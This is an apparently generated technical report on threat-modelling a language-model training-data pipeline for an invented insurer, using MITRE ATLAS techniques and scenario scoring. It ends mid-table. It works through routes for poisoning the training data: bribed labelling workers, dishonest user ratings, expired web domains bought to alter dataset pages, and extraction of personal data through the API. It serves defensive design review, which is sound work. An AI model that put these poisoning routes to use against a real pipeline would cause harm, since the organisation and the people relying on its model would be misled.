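# Threat Walkthroughs for AI Training-Data Pipelines, Using the MITRE ATLAS Catalogue of Attacks

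## Background: data pipelines, design reviews and the ATLAS catalogue

A threat walkthrough is one part of a security design review. Reviewers take the design for a system or change that nobody has built yet and choose concrete attacks, usually three to five. They follow each attack step by step through the design until it succeeds or something stops it. In this report, the system under review is a training-data pipeline, which consists of the systems and people that collect, label, clean, store and deliver the data a machine-learning model learns from. Reviewers can invent the attacks or draw them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

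### From collected data to a trained model

A pipeline begins with collection, when an organisation downloads public data, exports records from its own databases, buys data or logs what its users do. People then label each example with the answer that the model should learn to give, such as the category of an insurance claim. Software removes duplicates, broken records and details that should never reach the model, then stores the result in the format that the training program reads.

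Training is a long series of small corrections. The program feeds an example to the model, compares the output with the wanted answer, and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often billions of them in a language model) slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a model that somebody has already trained, with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In its simplest form one correction is

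$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t, y_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $x_t$ for the example, $y_t$ for its label, $\ell$ for the error and $\eta$ for a small step size. The finished model is the starting model plus the sum of these corrections. An attacker who alters one example or one label changes one term of that sum. He also changes the later terms, because the program computes them from parameters that the altered example has already moved. Deleting the record after training takes nothing out of the sum.

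A change to training data can outlast the access of the person who made it. An intruder with a stolen password loses access when the owner changes the password, but if he used it to alter training records, he may keep influencing the model's answers for as long as the model stays in service. The data poisoning entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) includes the same warning. The dependable remedies are to retrain on clean data or return to a model from before the change, and both require the team to know when the bad records arrived. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security design reviews, therefore asks whether a team could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset, quarantine the bad content and roll back.

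### The insurer's pipeline

The running example is an invented insurer that plans to fine-tune a public language model every week to sort claims into categories and draft replies. Staff claims handlers and outside brokers will use the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send the text of a claim and receive a category, a confidence score and a draft reply.

Reviewers work from a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's sources, processes and stores and the data that move between them. The insurer's diagram has six stores:

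- D1, the download store, holds copies of web pages from a public dataset.
- D2, the document store, holds past claims and the letters that belong to them.
- D3, the label store, holds the categories that an outside labelling firm assigns to claims.
- D4, the ratings log, holds the model's answers together with the users' ratings of them.
- D5, the training store, holds the cleaned and joined examples for the weekly run.
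- D6, the model registry, holds the public model and each week's fine-tuned version.

Three processes connect them. A preparation job cleans and joins the data, a training job fine-tunes the model, and the API serves it. Fifteen flows run between these parts and the people outside them.

| Flow | From | To | What moves | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Dataset's publisher and the listed websites | D1 | List of web addresses; pages | B1 |
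| F2 | Publisher of the language model | D6 | Public model | B1 |
| F3 | Policyholders | D2 | Claim forms and letters | B1 |
| F4 | D2 | Labelling firm | Claims that need a category | B3 |
| F5 | Labelling firm | D3 | Labels | B3 |
| F6 | API users | D4 | Ratings | B4 |
| F7 | D2 | Preparation job | Past claims and replies | B2 |
| F8 | D1, D3, D4 | Preparation job | Pages, labels, rated answers | none |
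| F9 | Preparation job | D5 | Finished training set | none |
| F10 | D5, D6 | Training job | Training set; public model | none |
| F11 | Training job | D6 | The week's fine-tuned model | none |
| F12 | D6 | API | The same model | none |
| F13 | API users | API | Text of a claim | B4 |
| F14 | API | API users | Category, confidence score, draft reply | B4 |
| F15 | Claims handlers | D2 | Final category and the reply as sent | none |

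The last column refers to trust boundaries, which are lines in the diagram where data or control passes between parties with different privileges or reliability. B1 separates the insurer from the public, meaning website owners, publishers and anyone who files a claim. B2 is inside the company. It separates the document store, which hundreds of employees can write to, from the machine-learning systems, which a handful of engineers control. B3 separates the insurer from the labelling firm, and B4 separates API users from the API and its ratings log.

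When drawn as a diagram, parts of the design look less safe than their description suggests. The document store counts as internal, but policyholders wrote much of its text (F3), and nothing marks that text as coming from outsiders when the preparation job reads it (F7). The public dataset is only a list of web addresses. Its publisher vouches for the list at most, since the pages come from whoever runs each website on the day of the download. Flow F15 crosses no boundary, but it deserves attention because it lets the model's replies return to its training data. Every weekly run starts from the public model, so a bad record should lose its influence once somebody deletes it from D5. But the model may already have drafted replies under that influence, and handlers may have sent some of them. Those replies are now in D2 and can return through F7 the following week.

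Marshall and colleagues want reviewers to be stricter than the boundaries alone require. They include training-data stores and the systems that host them in the threat model, and advise reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its provider. The insurer's signed contract with the labelling firm therefore gives little assurance about the labels, and it is more useful at B3 to ask what the pipeline would do with a batch of wrong ones.

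### Design reviews and the questions they ask

A design review is a structured examination of a system's design before anyone builds or changes the system. The team holds the review when the design is firm enough to draw but still easy to change. For the insurer, that is after the engineers have settled on the sources and jobs above, and before they download any data or send any claims out for labelling. The team repeats the review when the design changes, for instance when it adds a data source, replaces the labelling firm or opens the API to another group of users.

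Such a review is limited when a pipeline retrains weekly, because the data may change fifty times in a year while the design stays the same. Reviewers cannot vouch for the contents of D5 in any given week. They can only examine the checks that each week's data must pass.

The review also needs more than one kind of expert. Marshall and colleagues observe that the skills of security engineers and data scientists rarely overlap, and they wrote their guidance so that the two could talk in a structured way without learning each other's field. In the insurer's case, a security engineer can find out who has permission to write to D3, but a data scientist is better placed to judge whether two hundred wrong labels there would change the model's behaviour.

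Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could come to harm. Adam Shostack, who worked on the practice at Microsoft and wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), reduces it to four questions. To answer the first, "What are we working on?", the team draws a diagram of the system. A wrong or missing flow in the diagram makes the later answers unreliable. For "What can go wrong?", the team writes attack scenarios specific to the design, each with a named attacker, an entry point, a sequence of steps and a resulting harm. For "What are we going to do about it?", the team makes a decision on each scenario. It either adds a design control, which is a feature that blocks, limits or reveals a step of the attack, or accepts the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the chosen controls are in place. For "Did we do a good job?", the team checks that the diagram matches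 what the engineers will actually build, that every scenario ended in a decision and that someone can test the controls.

These questions apply to any system. Marshall and colleagues add a long list of questions for machine learning, several of which apply directly to the insurer. These include how a team would know that someone had tampered with its data, who can contribute to the datasets, and whether the model returns raw confidence scores. The insurer's model does return them, at F14, and the review has to establish whether any user needs them.

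STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is an older aid for working out what can go wrong. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Reviewers go through the diagram element by element and ask which of the six apply. At F5 somebody could pose as the labelling firm; at D5 somebody could tamper with the examples; D3 might have no log of who changed a label. The answers at F14 might disclose personal details, a flood of requests at F13 might exhaust the API, and an engineer might use the preparation job's broad read access to open claims he is not allowed to see. The method is quick and covers the whole diagram. However, its categories describe harms to software in general, so it can identify tampering with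 D5 as a threat but does not indicate which alterations would change a model's behaviour or how an attacker would make them.

### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS supplies some of that detail. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks. MITRE's description of the ATLAS data, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, presents the two catalogues as complementary. MITRE, Microsoft and a group of other organisations jointly produced the first version, which came out in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE renamed it ATLAS in 2021, and the name now stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems.

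The catalogue is a matrix whose columns are tactics, the goals an attacker may pursue during an operation. In the July 2026 release, MITRE lists sixteen in this order: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Fourteen of them refer to the matching tactic in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access, which covers every way of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to ordinary use of a product, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model or poisoning the target. The order is a reading aid, and a real attack may skip most of the columns. One method may also belong to several tactics. Phishing, for example, appears under both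 Initial Access and Lateral Movement.

Each tactic contains techniques, which are numbered descriptions of individual methods of attack. Some techniques have sub-techniques, more specific variants marked by a suffix. For example, AML.T0024 is "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", and AML.T0024.000 is its variant "Infer Training Data Membership". Each entry lists the kinds of system it applies to (predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents or ordinary enterprise systems) and the corresponding ATT&CK technique, if there is one. A reviewer can use these references to see which steps of a scenario the company's existing security staff already know how to handle. "Valid Accounts", the misuse of real credentials, has an ATT&CK counterpart, but training-data poisoning does not.

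Mitigations have their own identifiers, such as AML.M0007, "Sanitize Training Data". MITRE assigns each one to phases of a model's life, from "Business and Data Understanding" to "Monitoring and Maintenance", and to a category (policy, AI technique or conventional security technique). The descriptions are short and general, so a team still has to turn them into a control for a particular data store or flow. The catalogue also includes case studies, which describe incidents and security exercises as sequences of techniques to show how the techniques combine.

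Since September 2025, every technique has also had a maturity level, which grades the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. Feasible means that research has shown the technique to work. Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system. Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

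An ATLAS grade reflects the kind of evidence that exists for an attack, so a low grade does not mean the attack is difficult or unlikely. For example, searching journals and conference proceedings to learn how a company builds its models is graded Feasible, although it consists of reading papers. Grades can also differ within one family. AML.T0024 as a whole is graded Realized, as is its variant for copying a model through its API, but the variants for inferring membership and for reconstructing training data are graded Feasible. A reviewer who copies the parent's grade into a scenario about either Feasible variant overstates the evidence.

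### Monthly releases and the July 2026 changes

MITRE used to update the catalogue irregularly, three times in 2024 and five times between March and October 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases. They also reported that a project with industry partners, under way since 2024, had helped produce more than 45 new or expanded techniques and sub-techniques, over ten mitigations and over twenty case studies. The whole catalogue contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies as of the September 2025 release.

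The July 2026 release, version 2026.07, rearranged the entries that matter most to a training-data pipeline. It renamed AML.T0020 from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning". A new technique, AML.T0115 "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts", covers attackers who put corrupted material where victims will download it, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and the tools that AI agents use. The release no longer contains AML.T0019 (*Publish Poisoned Datasets*) or AML.T0058 (*Publish Poisoned Models*). It probably also removed "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, lists that entry among the additions of February 2026, and the numbering in the July release skips AML.T0104.

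| Older entry | Closest entry in July 2026 | Maturity in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 Poison Training Data | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
| AML.T0019 Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000 Datasets | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0058 Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001 Models | Realized |
| Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002 AI Agent Tools | Realized |

If a review cites AML.T0019 without naming a release, a reader of the July file will not find the entry. The change to AML.T0020 is harder to notice because the number stayed the same. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* still gives the old definition, which covers attackers who modify the data or the labels. The July definition also covers removing samples and manipulating feedback or data-collection processes. This affects how the insurer classifies flow F6, because an attacker who submits dishonest ratings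 through it to distort the model clearly fits the new definition but only doubtfully fits the old one. Two reviews of an unchanged design, one using each definition, could both report that they had covered AML.T0020, although only the later one would have had to examine the ratings.

Technique names are no more reliable than ID numbers as identifiers. "Datasets" is the title of both AML.T0115.000 and AML.T0002.000, and the second concerns attackers who collect public datasets for their own use. MITRE also updates its catalogues at different times. The page with the old definition is from D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, which kept the old wording after the July release of ATLAS. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026), but the July file of ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic that refers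 to the old ATT&CK tactic. A team that maps its scenarios to both ATLAS and ATT&CK has to record the version of each.

The header of the July file gives 27 May 2026 as the date of last modification, although MITRE changed AML.T0020 on 31 July, so it is better to record the version number than the date. The July file also has a new layout, with separate blocks in place of a list called "matrices". Scripts that follow MITRE's earlier instructions for programmers read the techniques from that list, so they will not be able to read the July file.

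A practical approach is to write the release, number, full name and maturity level beside every technique in a scenario, and to keep a copy of the data file with the review. ATLAS releases are monthly, so the July 2026 release is unlikely to remain the newest for long. A team that returns to its review after some months can start by checking the changelog in MITRE's data repository for the entries it cited.

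## How reviewers build and choose three to five attack scenarios

An ATLAS entry describes a method that could work against many systems. To find out whether it would work against a particular design, reviewers have to decide who the attacker is, where he gets in and what he gains. They start with the diagram, list possible techniques for each part, write candidate scenarios, choose three to five, and walk those through the design.

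### The people and the diagram

A pipeline review needs people from the business as well as security engineers and data scientists. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a short statement of principles from a group of practitioners, puts people and collaboration ahead of processes, methodologies and tools. The insurer would want these six in the room:

- The data engineer who will build the preparation job brings the diagram and a list of who can write to each store.
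- The data scientist knows how much each source contributes to the training set.
- The security engineer brings the ATLAS data file and knows how intruders usually get in.
- A claims supervisor knows which wrong category costs money.
- The manager of the labelling contract knows how the firm assigns, checks and pays for work.
- A privacy officer takes the scenarios about personal data. Marshall and colleagues class membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training set) as a privacy issue, and leave the response to privacy staff.

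The labelling firm stays away, because the review treats its staff as possible attackers. The contract manager can put questions to it beforehand.

The team then adds detail to the diagram. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends marking each arrow with the type of data and the transfer protocol. The protocol matters at F5. If the labelling firm sends one file a week over an encrypted connection, using a single account for the whole firm, the connection proves that the file came from the firm, but not which worker chose which label. Microsoft also warns that a team may need to treat data crossing a trust boundary as untrusted and validate it. Labels are hard to validate because a dishonest label is still a valid category name.

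Next, the team marks the assets, which are whatever an attacker would want to change, copy or destroy. D3 is an asset because the model learns from its categories which claims the insurer can pay without an inspection. D5 is an asset because it holds thousands of people's claims in one place. Marshall and colleagues suggest asking how one would attack the data sources to harm a competitor, which helps engineers think of their own sources as targets.

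### Listing techniques for each element

After the diagram is marked, the security engineer notes which ATLAS techniques could apply to each element. The technique numbers, short names and maturity levels below come from MITRE's July 2026 release.

| Pipeline element | Place in the diagram | Techniques to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Public source | F1, F2, D1 | AML.T0008.002 Domains (Demonstrated); AML.T0115.000 Datasets (Demonstrated); AML.T0010.002 Data (Realized); AML.T0010.003 Model (Realized) |
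| Labelling | F4, F5, D3 | AML.T0010.002 Data (Realized); AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |
| Feedback | F6, D4 | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning (Realized); AML.T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity (Demonstrated) |
| Storage | D2, D5, D6 | AML.T0012 Valid Accounts (Realized); AML.T0035 AI Artifact Collection (Realized); AML.T0036 Data from Information Repositories (Realized); AML.T0025 Exfiltration via Cyber Means (Realized); AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |
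| Training job | F10, F11 | AML.T0010.001 AI Software (Realized); AML.T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts (Realized); AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) |
| API | F13, F14 | AML.T0024.000 Infer Training Data Membership (Feasible); AML.T0024.001 Invert AI Model (Feasible); AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage (Demonstrated); AML.T0063 Discover AI Model Outputs (Demonstrated) |

Some entries fit the insurer closely. MITRE's "Domains" entry, for example, describes attackers who buy expired web addresses listed in a dataset and replace the content there, which could happen at F1.

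AML.T0010.002 is in two rows because its entry covers both public datasets and outside labelling services. Its number therefore does not show whether a scenario starts at B1 or B3. Its Realized grade applies to the whole entry, so it is not evidence that a labelling worker has ever carried out such an attack.

A list like this grows quickly. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 post on a security blog, works through the threats to a small image classifier called Husky AI. Microsoft's threat-modelling tool proposed 96. Embrace The Red picked nine to try, three of which were variations on sending altered or trial images to the model until it got one wrong. It dismissed the threat of users uploading wrongly labelled images because Husky AI did not learn from what its users sent. The insurer's model does learn from users, through F6, so the equivalent threat stays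 on the insurer's list. Each team has to do this sorting itself, and it helps to keep rejected threats in a bug tracker, with the reason for each, because a later design change may make one relevant.

### The parts of a usable scenario

A scenario needs a starting point and an end so that reviewers can walk it through a design. "Training data could be poisoned" has neither, and it is true of every pipeline, so nobody can show that it is wrong. A usable scenario has seven parts. The table defines each one and fills it in for an attack on the insurer's labels. In this example, ten workers at the firm categorise 2,000 claims a week, with one worker per claim, and about 100 of the claims concern burst pipes.

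| Part | What the team writes down | Labelling-firm scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and motive | Who acts, and what he gains | A labelling worker takes money from a builder who inflates repair bills for burst pipes and wants the claims to escape inspection |
| Access needed | What the attacker must already have | An ordinary login to the firm's labelling tool, and nothing at the insurer |
| Entry point | The flow and boundary where his influence enters | F5, across B3 |
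| Steps | What happens, in order, with technique numbers | AML.T0010.002 leading to AML.T0020, in the seven steps below |
| Harm | Who loses what | The insurer pays inflated bills without inspecting the damage (AML.T0048.000, Financial Harm) |
| Existing controls | What the design already has in the way | A supervisor at the firm rechecks fifty random labels a week; claims handlers can overrule the model |
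| Revealing observation | What somebody could see if the attack were under way | One worker marks burst-pipe claims "pay without inspection" far more often than his colleagues do |

The steps are:

1. The insurer sends the week's claims to the firm (F4), and some of the burst-pipe claims reach the worker.
2. He marks them "pay without inspection" although they need one (AML.T0010.002).
3. The firm sends its weekly file, and the insurer stores the labels in D3 (F5).
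4. The preparation job joins the false labels to their claims and writes them into the training set (F8, F9; AML.T0020).
5. The training job fine-tunes the model on that set, and the API serves the result (F10 to F12).
6. The builder's customers file new claims (F3). A handler sends the text to the API and receives "pay without inspection" with a draft reply (F13, F14).
7. The handler accepts both. The reply goes into D2 (F15), and the preparation job can pick it up for a later training set (F7).

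Only two of the steps in this scenario have an ATLAS number. The others are normal pipeline operations and ordinary insurance fraud. The scenario is useful because somebody in the room can contradict almost any line of it. For example, if the contract manager knows that two workers label every claim, the attacker would have to have an accomplice.

### Ranking the candidates

The team usually writes more scenarios than it has time to walk through, so it scores each one for likelihood and harm, for example from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how many people have the necessary access, how much money and effort the attack takes, what they gain and how likely they are to be caught. News of attacks on similar companies helps reviewers estimate likelihood, and Marshall and colleagues advise collecting it. ATLAS maturity levels are a poor substitute because they reflect the evidence for an attack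 rather than its probability.

Marshall and colleagues offer some default severity ratings for harm. They rate targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important. They rate model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs, as important, or as critical if the data are personal.

Here are six invented candidate scenarios for the insurer. The boundary given for each is the first one the attacker crosses, since most scenarios go on to cross several others.

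| Candidate | Enters at | Likelihood | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling worker lets burst-pipe claims through | B3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Labelling worker lets storm-damage claims through | B3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Brokers rate the model's answers dishonestly | B4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Broker gets the model to reproduce details of other people's claims | B4 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Intruder with a stolen employee password copies the training set | B2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
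| New owner of an expired web address changes pages in the public dataset | B1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the team has time for three scenarios and ranks them by score alone, it will choose both labelling scenarios and the dishonest ratings. The second labelling walkthrough would repeat the first with a different kind of damage, and the team would not examine the theft of personal data. With time for five, the team would still do both labelling walkthroughs and leave out B1.

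A coverage rule corrects this. The team first merges candidates that share an entry flow and the same techniques, recording the dropped candidate as a note on the one it keeps. It then takes the highest-scoring candidate at each boundary, starting with the highest score overall, and fills any remaining places by score. The five places now go to the burst-pipe labels, the dishonest ratings, the stolen training set, the expired web address, and the broker who extracts other people's details. Without the merging, the storm-damage labels would take the fifth place instead of the broker.

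A drawback of the rule is that it puts a scenario that scores 6 in fourth place, ahead of one that scores 12. A team with time for only four scenarios might reasonably swap them, and should write down that it did not examine B1. The scores cannot settle which should come first, because they are rough judgements. Multiplying the numbers treats a likelihood of 4 as twice a likelihood of 2, but nothing guarantees that it is.

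### FRAME, a published scoring method

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a more elaborate score for attacks on machine-learning systems and automates everything after an opening questionnaire. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker and answers questions on a scale from 0 to 1, such as how easily that attacker could manipulate inputs or how serious a wrong output would be. The method then calculates the feasibility of each attack $a$, written $F(a)$, by multiplying the scores of all the conditions the attack depends on, so an attack with many half-met conditions gets a low value.

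The method then takes the logarithm and rescales it against all the other attacks on its list:

$$N(a) = \frac{\log F(a) - m}{M - m}$$

where $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest values of $\log F$ on the list. (A tiny constant keeps the logarithm defined when $F$ is zero.) Next comes a success rate, $R(a)$, from a database of published attacks. If no published attack matches the system exactly, the method averages looser matches and gives them less weight. The final score is

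$$S(a) = \min\bigl(10 \cdot N(a) \cdot R(a) \cdot I(a),\ 10\bigr)$$

where $I(a)$ stands for impact. The full version calculates likelihood separately for digital and physical attacks and combines the two, but only the digital part concerns the insurer.

The printed formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts each consequence's severity from one and multiplies the results, so impact falls as the consequences get worse. Shapira and colleagues state that impact rises with severity, so they probably meant one minus that product. Suppose the labelling attack has $N = 0.92$, $R = 0.6$ and two consequences with severities of 0.7 and 0.4. The printed formula gives an impact of $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ and a score of about 1.0. The corrected formula gives an impact of 0.82 and a score of about 4.5. A team that adopts the method should use the corrected version.

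The questionnaire is probably the most useful part for a walkthrough, because it makes people state their assumptions about one attacker at a time. The scores are harder to use because rescaling gives the most feasible attack on the list a 1 and the least feasible a 0, however feasible they are in absolute terms. A score of 4.5 for a labelling worker therefore does not mean the same as a 4.5 for a broker, and the insurer needs to compare those two attackers.

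The database is also a weak fit for a language model because 56% of its publications are about computer vision, so the insurer's success rates would often come from looser matches. A language model extracted the records, and when Shapira and colleagues checked fifty of them by hand, they found an average accuracy of 0.8. The method ranks attacks only by score and has ChatGPT-4o write scenarios for the top five, so its users would still need their own coverage rule.

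### Walking a scenario through the design

During the walkthrough, one person reads out each step and the others answer three questions: what does the attacker need at this point, does the design provide it, and would anybody notice? The answers should come from the design documents where possible. If nobody knows an answer, the team records an open question with a name and a date. The team also continues past any step that an existing control should stop, to find out what happens if the control fails.

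The labelling scenario changes at its first step. The team had assumed that the firm spreads claims evenly, which would give each of the ten workers about ten burst-pipe claims a week. The contract manager reports that two specialists handle all the burst-pipe claims. The dishonest worker, as one of those specialists, therefore gets about fifty a week, which is half of the burst-pipe claims and 2.5% of all the week's labels.

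At step 2 the team tests the supervisor's recheck. A random sample of fifty labels includes at least one false one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{50} \approx 0.72$$

On average, the supervisor would find and correct only 1.25 false labels a week. If honest workers get 3% of labels wrong, he would also find about 1.5 honest mistakes in the same sample. The firm does not group mistakes by worker or by type of claim, so the false labels look like honest mistakes, and nearly all of the fifty get through.

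At step 3, the firm leaves workers' names out of its file, so the insurer cannot compare the two specialists. That comparison would show the difference at once. The preparation job at step 4 checks only that each category exists.

At step 5 the data scientist must judge whether the false labels would change the model. If a tenth of the burst-pipe labels were false, the model would probably still learn the correct answer from the rest. If half were false, it might well learn the wrong answer, at least for some claims. She can test this before the launch by fine-tuning one copy of the model on correct labels and another on a set with the same share of false labels as in the attack. The attack is plausible only because of the contract manager's fact about specialists, which no security engineer would have known.

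That leaves the claims handler at step 6, who can overrule the model. The claims supervisor doubts he would, because the draft reply is ready to send and the claim looks routine. Step 7 would complicate later cleanup, because replies already in D2 would remain there after somebody corrected the labels in D3.

The attack therefore causes harm in the design as drawn. The team records where each existing control fell short, what it could not establish, and which information the insurer would need to detect the attack. The team can then decide how to respond.

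### Where the method comes from

Software architects traced scenarios through unbuilt systems well before anyone applied the idea to training data. The best-known version is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 2000 report. In ATAM, a system's stakeholders write short scenarios, each with a stimulus, the conditions under which it arrives and the response they want. They vote on which scenarios matter most, and evaluators trace those through the architecture. A threat walkthrough keeps this sequence but replaces the stimulus with an attacker, who, unlike a surge in traffic, can look for another way in when the first one fails.

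ATAM also contributes the idea of a tradeoff point, a design decision that helps one quality and hurts another. For example, leaving the names out of the labelling firm's file protects the workers' privacy but prevents the insurer from tracing a bad label.

Such methods took the idea of describing the attacker from requirements engineering, where a use case describes how someone uses a system to get something done. John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed "abuse cases" in 1999, which describe harmful interactions and the resources, skills and objectives of the people behind them. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl proposed "misuse cases" in 2000, which they drew in inverted colours on the same diagram as ordinary use cases. The first two parts of the scenario template, motive and access, come from this work.

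### A few deep scenarios, full enumeration or attack trees

The Software Engineering Institute surveyed twelve threat-modelling methods and recommended none over the others, leaving each project to choose according to its needs. For a training-data pipeline, the serious alternatives to examining a few scenarios in depth are going through every element of the pipeline in turn and building attack trees.

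Deep scenarios are best at finding weaknesses that no single element contains. The specialists at the firm, the missing names in its file and the busy claims handler are each unremarkable but dangerous in combination, and a reviewer who studies D3 on its own sees only one of them. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a software engineer who has written about scenario-based threat modelling, argues that a systems diagram can lead to wrong conclusions if it leaves out something like a build server, whereas a few scenarios can produce a lot of insight even though scenarios are incomplete by nature. His argument works less well for a walkthrough, which follows its scenarios through a systems diagram. If the insurer's engineers had forgotten to draw F15, the walkthrough would not have included the seventh step.

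Enumeration's advantage is breadth. The insurer's diagram has fifteen flows, six stores and three processes, so asking all six STRIDE questions of each means at most 144 questions. At two minutes each, that takes a little under five hours, about as long as a set of walkthroughs. Embrace The Red says such lists are repetitive and can overwhelm people, but that they raise issues a reviewer would not have thought of. It names repudiation as one that people often forget. The missing names in the labelling file are a repudiation problem, and an hour with STRIDE might have found it without a scenario about a dishonest worker. Enumeration is less useful for ranking problems, because in a list of 144 answers the missing names look no worse than dozens of other gaps.

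Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, start from the attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while an AND node needs all of them. If each leaf has a cost, the cheapest attack follows from two rules:

$$c_{\text{OR}} = \min_i c_i \qquad c_{\text{AND}} = \sum_i c_i$$

Suppose an attacker wants to get burst-pipe claims past inspection. Bribing a labelling worker costs £2,000, stealing a worker's login and defeating the second login check costs £3,500 (£500 plus £3,000), and corrupting the ratings costs £6,000. If the insurer raises the cost of a bribe by £8,000, the attacker switches to the stolen login and spends only £1,500 more. A single scenario would miss this because it follows only one route. However, each goal needs its own attack tree, and the costs are usually guesses.

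These methods work well together. The technique table is already a light form of enumeration, and the insurer could use a small tree for the most harmful goal to see which route to walk next if it closes the first. If there is time for only one method, deep scenarios are the better choice for a pipeline like this, where false data can pass through half a dozen systems before it does harm.

### Whether three to five is the right number

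Reviewers seem to use three to five scenarios out of habit. Marshall and colleagues do not set a number, Embrace The Red chose nine threats, and Shapira and colleagues use their top five without arguing for that number. There may be no experiment that compares reviews with three, five and ten scenarios. The range most likely comes from the length of a meeting, since five 45-minute walkthroughs take nearly four hours.

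Kaplan-Moss comes closest to justifying the choice of three to five scenarios. He compares scenarios to usability tests, in which Jakob Nielsen found that five users reveal about as much as a much larger group. In Nielsen's model, if each user has a probability $p$ of running into a given problem, then $n$ users find a share $1 - (1-p)^n$ of the problems. With his figure of 0.31 for $p$, five users find about 84%.

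The model assumes that every user could run into every problem, but each scenario can reveal only some weaknesses. The labelling scenario passes through twelve of the insurer's fifteen flows but tests them only against false labels. Neither it nor ten more labelling scenarios could reveal a weakness at F1. The scenarios need to differ from one another, so the design is a better guide than the model to how many are needed. The insurer has four boundaries, and at B4 it faces two different attacks, one that puts false ratings in and one that takes personal details out. Covering all of these takes at least five scenarios.

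## How attackers get false data into a training set

Three of the five scenarios the insurer's team chose put false data into the pipeline, through an expired web address, a dishonest labelling worker and dishonest ratings. The table below adds two routes those scenarios don't cover: a dataset the attacker publishes, and direct write access to the insurer's data stores. The maturity levels come from MITRE's July 2026 release of ATLAS.

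| Route | What the attacker needs | Where it enters | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Control of a listed website, or an edit that survives until the next snapshot | F1, across B1 | AML.T0010.002 Data (Realized) |
| Published dataset | An account on a site where people share datasets | F1, across B1 | AML.T0115.000 Datasets (Demonstrated) |
| Labelling firm | A worker's login | F5, across B3 | AML.T0010.002 Data (Realized) |
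| User feedback | An API account | F6, across B4 | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning (Realized) or AML.T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity (Demonstrated) |
| Write access | An account that can change D2, D3 or D5 | F7, across B2, or directly in D3 or D5 | AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |

AML.T0020 can apply to all five routes, because the model eventually learns from the false data. AML.T0010.002 also applies when somebody corrupted the data before the victim received it. AML.T0059 applies when the attacker wants to make a dataset useless or untrustworthy and does not care which errors the model learns.

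### Web pages that change after listing

Many large datasets, like the insurer's public one, are only lists of web addresses, often with a caption or label for each, because distributing copies of the content would cost the maintainer too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the content at an address can change after the maintainer lists it and before a user downloads it. They called an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different versions of the same page.

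Website owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve new content at the old addresses, so the attacker does not have to break into anything. He cannot add addresses to the list or change its captions, but he does not need to know when the insurer will download the pages, because every download after his purchase will contain his version.

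Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could take over in this way. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and checked which expired names were for sale. An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 captioned images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 in 2023. The next table shows what $1,000 would have bought in four of the original datasets and in Falcon RefinedWeb, which came out after the first version of the study. The shares are minimums, and the last column multiplies them by the size of each dataset.

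| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
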